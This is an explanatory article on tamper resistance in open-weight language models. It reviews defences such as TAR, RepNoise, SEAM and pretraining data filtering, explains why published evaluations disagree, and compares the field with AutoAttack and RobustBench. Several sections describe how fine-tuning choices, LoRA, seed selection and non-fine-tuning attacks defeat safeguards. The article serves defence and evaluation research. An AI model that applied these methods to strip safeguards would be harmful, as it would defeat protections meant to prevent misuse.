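# Standard attack suites and maintained leaderboards for tamper-resistant open-weight models

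## Open weights, tampering and what a leaderboard would measure

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what text the model produces. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known families. Developers usually train safeguards into these models before release so that, for example, a model refuses to help with a crime or contains little information about making a pathogen more dangerous. Tampering means weakening those safeguards by changing the weights or the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs). Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives tampering by an attacker with a stated budget.

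Researchers have proposed dozens of defences to raise tamper resistance, but they test them with different attacks, data and measures of success, and published evaluations of the same defence often disagree. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for running such tests, states that the field has no standard approach to evaluation. Image classification once had a similar problem and now has a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, and a public ranking, RobustBench. Should every defence for open-weight models likewise face the same maintained set of attacks, with the results in one public table?

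### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A company that serves a model over the internet can screen what users type and what the model answers, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how few of these protections remain once the weights are public. A filter is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave it out, and the company can't see the queries. Nor can the company withdraw a model if it finds a problem after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, but it could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that rules about who gets access also fail, because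 everyone already has access.

Some defences act while a customer fine-tunes a model, and others repair the model afterwards. Both require someone to control the fine-tuning, as a company that sells fine-tuning as a service does. A publisher of weights lacks that control, so Hossain and colleagues concentrate on defences that developers build in before release.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat model that much of this work shares. The defender releases a model with a safeguard and can't intervene afterward. The attacker has unrestricted access to the weights and is limited only by compute. The paper gives 500 steps of further training as an example of a reasonable limit. It excludes attackers who could use a large fraction of the original training compute, since they could train their own model without a safeguard.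 Hossain and colleagues add that an attack succeeds only if the tampered model complies with more harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability, because a compliant model that can't do anything is of little use to an attacker.

People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this hard enough to deter attackers. If that is right, tamper resistance is a matter of degree, and a score for it means little unless it is reported with the amount of fine-tuning and data the attacker was allowed.

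### Fine-tuning in brief

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In each training step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. That direction comes from the gradient, a calculation of how the error would change with each weight. The learning rate sets how far the weights move per step. If it is too low, the model changes little, and if it is too high, the model may lose abilities it had.

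Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, leave the original weights frozen and train small added matrices instead, which takes far fewer computing resources. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory use compared with full fine-tuning. The result of an attack can also vary with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the examples, so Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times and averaged the results.

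Developers who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can unintentionally weaken its refusals, and Hossain and colleagues count this as tampering too.

### Refusing and not knowing

Safeguards in the weights come in two kinds. A refusal safeguard makes a model decline to answer harmful questions even though it may know the answers, while an ignorance safeguard leaves it without the knowledge to answer them. Developers can try to produce ignorance by unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove a body of knowledge the model already has, or by filtering that knowledge out of the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from.

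Refusal tends to be shallow. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes work showing that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, and that a little more training can remove it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) report a consistent result in *Representation Noising*. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless inputs by a model's activations alone, and the classifiers did no better after a harmful fine-tuning attack than before it. They concluded that the attack had taught the model nothing new about harm and had used what was already there.

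A model's ignorance of a subject should in principle be harder to undo, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject and needs material to do so. But unlearning may not produce ignorance. Many unlearned models recover their scores quickly under fine-tuning, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

### Four defences that recur

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, trains a model against simulated attacks. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round the training program fine-tunes the model briefly as an attacker would, checks how well the safeguard held, and then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, the defender looks for weights θ that minimise

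λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

where E is an average over the simulated attacks, L_TR is low when the safeguard survives, L_retain is low when the model still behaves normally on harmless text, and the two λs set the balance. The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. When the method simply maximised the attacker's error, the error shot up for the first few steps of the simulated attack and stayed low afterwards. Rewarding uncertainty in the model's predictions instead held the attacker back along the whole run. On questions about hazardous biology, an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%, and the TAR version averaged 35.2% after 26 different attacks, where guessing gives 25%. The price was general knowledge, which fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. For refusal the gain was much smaller: after tampering, jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's refusals)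 succeeded 63.9% of the time, against 72.5% for the ordinary model.

RepNoise, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, works on representations, the patterns of activation that a text produces inside the model. Its training objective has three parts: keeping the model's performance on harmless text, making harmful answers less likely, and pushing the representations of harmful text towards random noise, so that later fine-tuning has little structure to build on. The defence seems to need to change the earliest layers, because the protection vanished when Rosati and colleagues froze them during the defence training. Across six attack strengths, a classifier scored the defended Llama-2 model at or below 0.13 for harmfulness and the undefended model between 0.47 and 0.74. Rosati and colleagues also report that higher learning rates or more data can defeat RepNoise, as can harmful questions from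 a collection that the defender did not train on.

SEAM, a defence described in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), trains a model so that the gradient for harmful examples points the opposite way from the gradient for harmless ones. A training step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else. An added term makes harmful answers harder to learn, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. Under weak attacks the defended model stayed mostly harmless. Under the strongest, its score on a set of general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them. Wang and colleagues also tried several attacks adapted to the defence, including mixing harmless examples into the training data, and none broke it by their criterion. But they leave to future research attacks built specifically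 to learn a harmful task while preserving general ability, which an attacker who knew about SEAM would presumably try.

Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, when the developer assembles the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged any document with two or more suspect terms, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents, without noticeably reducing general ability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the same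 comparison withstood. The filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as favouring filtering for removing knowledge of whole scientific fields, but much less for preventing simple tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply.

### What the standard tests measure

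StrongREJECT scores harmful answers. It consists of 313 requests that the major providers forbid and an automatic grader, usually another language model, that reads each answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because many jailbreak studies counted any answer without a refusal as a success. One such study had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their grader computes

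score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does willing nonsense. An answer that complies but rates only 0.25 on each quality scores 0.25. Compared with human raters, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale, and the StrongREJECT grader by 0.01.

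The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge closely related to dangerous information but deliberately leave out the dangerous information itself. A model with a low score therefore probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

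WMDP has weaknesses that matter for any ranking based on it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its multiple-choice biology questions right, so a model can appear knowledgeable by exploiting patterns in the answers. They used two cleaned-up subsets instead. The benchmark has also existed in more than one size (Tamirisa and colleagues count 3,668 questions), so two WMDP scores may not be based on the same questions.

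Most studies measure general ability with MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced as a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, from high-school psychology to professional exams. It is now too easy for strong models, as *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) notes, and some of its questions are faulty. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced a harder successor that requires more reasoning and has ten options instead of four, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 25% to 10%. It has over 12,000 questions, of which Hossain and colleagues use a sample of 560 to save computing time. They also checked it against other tests. When tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

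### From a toolkit to a leaderboard

At a minimum, a public leaderboard would show a model's hazard score and general-ability score after an attack. Rosati and colleagues go further and want a defence to increase the number of steps an attacker needs, preserve ordinary performance, work against harmful data the defender never saw, and let honest users keep fine-tuning the model for harmless purposes. A defence could meet the first two requirements and still be useless to people who download open weights to adapt them.

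Some of the necessary software already exists. TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit both run several kinds of tampering on a model and score the results. A leaderboard would also need somebody to run one fixed, versioned attack suite on every defended checkpoint (the weights a developer saves after applying a defence), publish all the results together, and keep the suite current. Its value would depend largely on which attacks the suite includes. For example, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested defences built to resist fine-tuning against attacks that involve no fine-tuning, which raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Casper and colleagues warn that testing everything would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which attack configurations are necessary and which are redundant.

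## Why published evaluations of the same defence disagree

The best-documented disagreement concerns RepNoise and TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked the two teams' released checkpoints again, partly with the teams' own attacks and code. They chose these defences because both teams had clearly stated the attacker they had in mind and what would count as failure. They used only fine-tuning, the only kind of attack that either team claimed to resist, and consulted both teams to check their re-implementations. Small changes to the tests made both defences fail. The study came out in December 2024, and most later arguments for a standard test of tamper resistance cite it.

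### Repeating the same attack

The code that Rosati and colleagues used to test RepNoise presented the training examples in the same order every time, and the attacked model always chose the most probable next word, so repeating the attack would give the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the checkpoint, data, settings and scoring, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so the original measurements were sound, but they covered only one order of the examples. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 after the same attack.

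TAR showed the same pattern. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each. In the published results, two of these attacks had recovered nothing and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60%, not far below the 71% of the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The published numbers lay within the range of the repeated runs.

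Tamirisa and colleagues repeated their attacks and meant to shuffle the examples, but Qi and colleagues found that a software library in the TAR code could undo the shuffling or replace the chosen seed with a default. The repeated runs may therefore have varied much less than intended.

Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, because an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the most harmful result, while the defender cannot choose the seed. Five runs are not many, however, and picking the most harmful of several runs will tend to make any model look worse, defended or not.

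### Different code for the same attack

Qi and colleagues then ran the attacks with a widely used training program from Hugging Face. After these attacks, models defended with RepNoise were as harmful as undefended ones. Against TAR, the attacks became more consistent and generally more successful.

A fault in the RepNoise attack code may explain part of the disagreement. Code that fine-tunes a model to answer questions normally measures the error on the answer alone. The original code also counted the question and the padding (filler that brings all examples to the same length), so part of each training step was spent learning to predict text of no use to an attacker. This would weaken the attack and make the defence look stronger.

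The two sets of RepNoise runs differed in how the attacked model chose its words, as well as in the training program. In Qi and colleagues' runs it chose with some randomness, whereas in the original runs it always took the most probable word. Qi and colleagues record this in their appendix but describe the training program as the only difference. The training program may therefore not account for the whole gap.

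They also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. To see whether this mattered, they built attack and test sets with no overlap and repeated the comparison. The defended and undefended models still scored about the same, so the overlap had not caused the disagreement.

### Small changes of configuration

One of the new attacks on TAR differed from an original attack only in its learning-rate schedule. The original attack's results varied widely and it sometimes failed, while the altered one consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge using about the same amount of compute. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to instability in the first steps of fine-tuning a TAR model.

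Tamirisa and colleagues had already seen this kind of sensitivity. When they switched one attack from full fine-tuning to LoRA and changed nothing else, the attack largely broke the safeguard. But only 2 of the 28 attacks in the average they first published used LoRA, and 20 of the 28 were variants of one fine-tuning attack on one dataset. A reader who saw only the average could think much better of TAR than one who read the individual results.

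A bigger change in the attacker's budget can reverse the conclusion. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, a defence that trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less. After they tuned its settings on Qwen3-8B, a short attack with very little harmful data reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.07, against 0.56 on the undefended model. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster they tried scored at least 0.82. Somebody protecting a fine-tuning service against a little bad data could reasonably call Booster a success, but it fails for somebody publishing weights.

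### How the test puts the question

Accuracy on WMDP can change a lot without any tampering. The usual procedure gives the model a question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next word. Chat models, however, normally receive text in a template that marks the user's and the assistant's parts, and many programs also add a marker for the start of the text. The table shows the biology accuracy, in per cent, that Qi and colleagues measured with and without these additions, including results for both released versions of the TAR model.

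| Format of the question | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Plain text with start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Chat template with start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

With plain text, version 1 scores 47 points below the undefended model and appears to have lost the knowledge entirely. With the template and the start marker, the gap narrows to 15 points, partly because the undefended model does worse in that format.

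Version 1 retained more knowledge than even these figures show. In the chat format, it tended to write a sentence instead of starting with a letter, so the probabilities of the four letters were a poor guide to its answer. When GPT-4o or human readers picked the answer out of the full text, accuracy was above 45%. An evaluator who used only the standard procedure would have wrongly concluded that TAR had removed this knowledge.

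### Several models called TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues announced on 14 October 2024 that they had found contamination in one of their training datasets, and released version 2. The "retain" set, meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, contained many biology examples, so one part of the training counteracted the other. Removing those examples fixed the sensitivity to prompt format, and version 2 scores close to random guessing in every row of the table.

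Version 2 of TAR was still vulnerable to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used it for their results on seeds, training code and configuration, and also found that it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions. Two evaluators of "TAR" could therefore disagree about whether a chat template brings the knowledge back, and both be right about the checkpoint they used.

Re-implementations multiply the versions further. TAR's original training program simulates an attacker who takes 64 steps. Hossain and colleagues point out that the code published with another defence, T-Vaccine, contains a "TAR" whose simulated attacker takes a single step. They also had mixed success in reproducing other defences:

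- For T-Vaccine, they measured 7% harmful answers in a test where its developers had reported 14.97%.
- For SDD, which trains a model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, they saw little effect until they raised the defence's learning rate to 40 times the published value.
- For RSN-Tune, which retrains the neurons most active on harmful questions, they found no benefit, even with the original code.

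A re-implemented defence could score badly because of flaws in the re-implementation. A leaderboard can avoid most of this problem by testing the checkpoints that developers submit and recording the exact version of each.

### Different tests of harm and ability

Results from different tests are hard to compare, even if each is perfectly repeatable. Hossain and colleagues tabulate which of six common measures the developers of four defences used. The four are TAR; Vaccine, which trains a model to keep its safe behaviour when its internal representations shift; circuit breakers, which disrupt the representations behind harmful answers; and latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's activations during training.

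| Defence | Measures of harm | Measures of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | none of those listed | MMLU |
| Vaccine | BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions | SST2, a test of classifying sentiment |
| Circuit breakers | none of those listed | Open LLM, a set of general tests |
| LAT | StrongREJECT; GPT-4 as a judge | none of those listed |

No two of the four defences in the table share a measure. The table exaggerates the gaps somewhat, because it includes only a selection of six measures and omits WMDP, TAR's main hazard test. But nobody could rank the defences from the results listed, because a high score for classifying sentiment after fine-tuning and a high score on MMLU are evidence of different abilities.

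There is also no reliable way to convert one measure into another. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with six models in eight ways, changes in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with changes in three other measures of harmful compliance. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures ranked the 48 cases identically. With correlations this low, two measures can easily rank two similar defences in opposite orders.

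Evaluations that use the same benchmark can still disagree because they use different graders. StrongREJECT comes with two graders, a large language model that follows written criteria and a smaller model trained to imitate its scores. Hossain and colleagues used both on CRL, a defence that groups the representations of harmful requests together so that the model can't answer them in detail. With the large grader, CRL and the undefended model both averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks, so the defence appeared to achieve nothing. With the small grader, CRL averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, suggesting a modest improvement.

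### Thousands of steps or several hundred

According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose defences often report that their models resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But in tests by other teams, the best defences withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues say this is also true of methods designed specifically for tamper resistance, and that models which resist for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

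The comparison mixes two units, examples and steps. At a batch size of 32, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps, so a developer's "ten thousand examples" and an outsider's "several hundred steps" might describe the same result. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures as steps, which makes the gap look clearer than it is.

For TAR, at least, the gap is real. Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy in runs of 1,000. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

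O'Brien and colleagues reported 10,000 steps, not 10,000 examples, for pretraining data filtering, but that figure also comes from the team that built the models. Given what happened to TAR, it would be worth having another team try to beat it.

Later re-tests support the conclusion that published results overstate tamper resistance. Hossain and colleagues ran automated searches over attack settings against 21 models, five of them with defences. Every model reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. The released TAR model did somewhat better than its undefended counterpart, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower. These tests concern refusal, so they do not replicate the experiment by Qi and colleagues, which tested whether TAR had removed hazardous knowledge.

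### What a shared protocol would settle

Much of this disagreement is avoidable. If evaluators ran the same attack code with the same number of seeds, kept test questions out of the training data, used one grader and named the exact checkpoint, their results for a given attack should differ only by chance. Qi and colleagues call for this kind of standardised evaluation. Evaluators can't test every prompt format, but testing a few reasonable ones would have exposed the problem with version 1 of TAR.

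Shared code would also spread mistakes. If the faulty error calculation in the RepNoise tests had been part of a common toolkit, every team using it would have got the same overly favourable result, and their agreement would have made that result look more trustworthy. Common code is an improvement only if people outside the project inspect it and compare it with other implementations.

A shared protocol can only partly settle how attacks are configured. An automated search covers only the settings its designers chose to vary, and the search by Hossain and colleagues, which ran 40 trials for most attacks on each model, does not vary every setting that Qi and colleagues changed. Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack by studying how fine-tuning a TAR model went wrong and designing around the problem. This is an adaptive attack, and anyone compiling a list of attacks before TAR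 existed would have had no particular reason to include it. Qi and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks as well as standard ones.

A protocol also cannot test for a kind of attack that its designers left out or did not think of. Several laboratories could run the same fine-tuning attacks on TAR and SEAM, get the same results, and still miss what Kuo and colleagues found without fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can use the rating to compare safes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

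## How image classification got AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who defend image classifiers had the same trouble some years earlier. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck", and tiny deliberate changes to the picture can make it choose the wrong one. Many published defences against such changes failed when somebody tried a better attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow existing guidelines for testing defences could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence, and built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, followed in the same year.

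### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still see the same thing. Let x be a picture, written as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, let y be its correct class, and let f(x) be the class that the classifier chooses. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to those values, such that

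f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the size of the attacker's changes. In the most common version p is ∞, which makes ‖δ‖ₚ the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255. Image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value by at most 8 levels. When p is 2, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

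Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the limit. Researchers can't try every perturbation, and calculating the exact figure is impractical for large models, so they run attacks and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause errors that the others missed. Tests of tamper resistance likewise give only an upper bound on how resistant a model is.

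### The four attacks

Before AutoAttack, most researchers used projected gradient descent (PGD). It works like fine-tuning turned around: the weights stay fixed, the picture changes, and each step increases the error instead of reducing it. In symbols,

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · ∇L(xₖ)),

where L is the error, ∇L its gradient, η the step size, and P an operation that moves the picture back to the nearest allowed one if a step has gone past the limit. The attacker has to choose η, and the best value differs from one classifier to another. A poor choice makes the attack weak and the defence look strong.

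APGD, or Auto-PGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and stops at fixed points to check its progress. In a run of 100 steps the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either of two things has happened since the last one:

- fewer than 75% of the steps increased the error, or
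- the best result so far has not improved, and the step size did not change at the last check.

After halving its step size, APGD goes back to the best image found so far and continues from there. This lets it explore with large steps early on and refine the result with smaller ones later. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers, using three measures of error. Depending on the measure, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 to 37 classifiers. Most of the exceptions were defences that distort the gradient, where very large steps amount to a kind of random search and work better.

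AutoAttack contains two forms of APGD because cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, has a weakness. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose the scores are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two others. Cross-entropy converts them into probabilities, and the correct class gets about 87%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but the probability of the correct class then rounds to 100% and the gradient to zero. This leaves the attack with no direction to follow, so the classifier appears robust.

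The second form uses a measure that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the picture towards one particular wrong class at a time and tries nine of them. The choice of measure can decide the whole result: one classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy form and 0% under the DLR form.

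FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the limit. It also uses gradients, but it works on some classifiers whose gradients are unreliable for APGD. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help, based only on the classifier's output, which it can query up to 5,000 times.

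Croce and Hein fixed all the remaining settings once and used the same values for every dataset and classifier, so users have nothing to tune. They chose the four attacks by hand, but *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a later method that assembles such a set automatically from AutoAttack's components.

### A small example

AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. It runs the attacks in order, each only on the pictures the classifier still gets right. If a classifier gets nine of ten pictures right before any attack, the first attack runs on those nine.

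| Attack | Pictures it could break alone | Robust accuracy from this attack alone | Newly broken in sequence | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| APGD, DLR | 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 4 | 5 |
| FAB | 3, 4 | 70% | none | 5 |
| Square Attack | 1, 5 | 70% | 5 | 4 |

Four pictures survive every attack, so the robust accuracy is 40%. An evaluator who used only the best single attack would have reported 60%, and one who averaged the results of the four attacks would have reported 65%. Running the attacks in sequence also saves time, because later attacks skip the pictures on which an earlier one succeeded.

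The same thing happens with real classifiers. A classifier with the k-winners-take-all defence had 79.28% accuracy before any attack. FAB did not break a single image, the two forms of APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, because APGD broke some images that Square Attack did not.

### How far the published scores fell

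Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 classifiers without random components, all but one had lower robust accuracy than published. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for 8. The exception differed from its published figure by only 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested defences that add randomness, averaging over repeated runs, and all nine results were lower than published, seven of them by more than 10 points.

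The re-test also changed the order of the defences. The first three rows of this table are the defences whose developers had reported the highest scores on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit. The last row is ordinary adversarial training, a 2018 method that trains a classifier on adversarial examples, much as TAR trains a language model against simulated tampering.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
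|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The two newer methods with the highest published scores turned out to be weaker than the method they were meant to improve on. This is probably the best argument for a common test. AutoAttack lowered some scores more than others, so the published scores were an unreliable guide to which ideas to pursue.

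A few classifiers have a mathematically proven lower bound on robust accuracy, which makes it possible to check AutoAttack itself. One classifier of handwritten digits had a proven minimum of 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. None of the four defences for language models described earlier has a comparable proof, so evaluators cannot check an attack suite this way. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

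### RobustBench and its entry rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains what its design took from earlier attempts at a shared ranking. Two competitions had fixed deadlines, so they captured only the best defences at the time. The DEEPSEC benchmark averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst result. The RobustML site collected claims and invited others to refute them, but it ran no attacks itself, and too few people volunteered. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack on each entry as a baseline, stays open to new entries, and accepts results from other attacks as well.

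It restricts what people can enter. A classifier must:

- have gradients that are not generally zero, since most of AutoAttack relies on them;
- give the same output every time for the same picture, because randomness makes standard attacks much less effective and leaves even the definition of robust accuracy unclear;
- not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, which would make gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

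Classifiers that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. Evaluating them properly means designing an attack for each one, which takes a lot of time. Croce and colleagues preferred a dependable ranking of fewer defences to an open one with inflated scores. They concede that the rules may discourage some lines of research, and they promise to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

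Developers must also publish a paper describing the method and give the classifier's weights to the maintainers, but they do not have to release the weights publicly. The maintainers then run the evaluation themselves. They can temporarily list a score that the developers measured, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if the developers never provide the weights.

Many of the entries can be downloaded from a collection called the Model Zoo, which loads a classifier in two lines of code. The collection is useful for testing attacks as well as defences. Researchers had been testing new attacks on the same two well-known classifiers, and on one of these the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. Researchers can overfit an attack to two familiar classifiers, just as they can overfit a defence to a familiar attack, and a collection of more than 80 classifiers makes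 that harder.

### The warning flag and outside evaluations

Square Attack uses less information than the three gradient attacks, so it should rarely do better. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, and RobustBench flags the entry as potentially unreliable.

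The idea came from k-winners-take-all, a defence on which Square Attack had improved on the other attacks by more than 10 points. The defence's developers had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, it dropped to 7.40%.

Each entry has two scores: the result from AutoAttack, and the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found. The maintainers of RobustBench regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. Anyone can submit a lower result, and sometimes the developers do so themselves. The second score can change the ranking, as it did in the main CIFAR-10 table. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduced the table from about 2024 as test data for a language model. A defence that added a "stable neural ODE" component to an existing robust classifier had the highest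 AutoAttack score, 71.28%, though AutoAttack had flagged the result as potentially unreliable. When an evaluator tested the defence on adversarial images crafted against the original classifier, its score fell to 64.20% and the entry dropped to twelfth place.

RobustBench lists a similar case. MeanSparse, another addition to an existing classifier, raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%. An attack that approximates the part of the classifier that obstructs the gradient lowered the score to 68.94%. Both additions ended up with lower scores than the classifiers they were supposed to improve, so they may have done nothing except hinder the standard attacks. A leaderboard for open-weight models that published only the scores from its own attack suite would show additions like these as improvements.

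### Size and upkeep

In 2021 RobustBench had 127 entries in seven tables, 63 of them in the main CIFAR-10 table. Carlini's copy of that table has 95 rows, including one undefended classifier. By about August 2025 the Model Zoo had more than 190 listings and the full leaderboard somewhat more, according to the project description reproduced on the *robustbench* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had reached 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the adversarial training of 2018. Some of that progress came from larger networks and millions of extra synthetic images, which are listed beside the leaderboard entries.

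Activity on RobustBench has since slowed. Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to the code on 31 March 2025 and a package release on 11 April. At the end of August 2025 the project was still open, with six unresolved issues, but its main tables had no entries dated after 2024. In April 2026 the website still listed the same classifiers in fourth to seventh place. Even so, *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. A ranking can evidently remain the reference for years after people stop updating it often, so readers may be relying on old scores.

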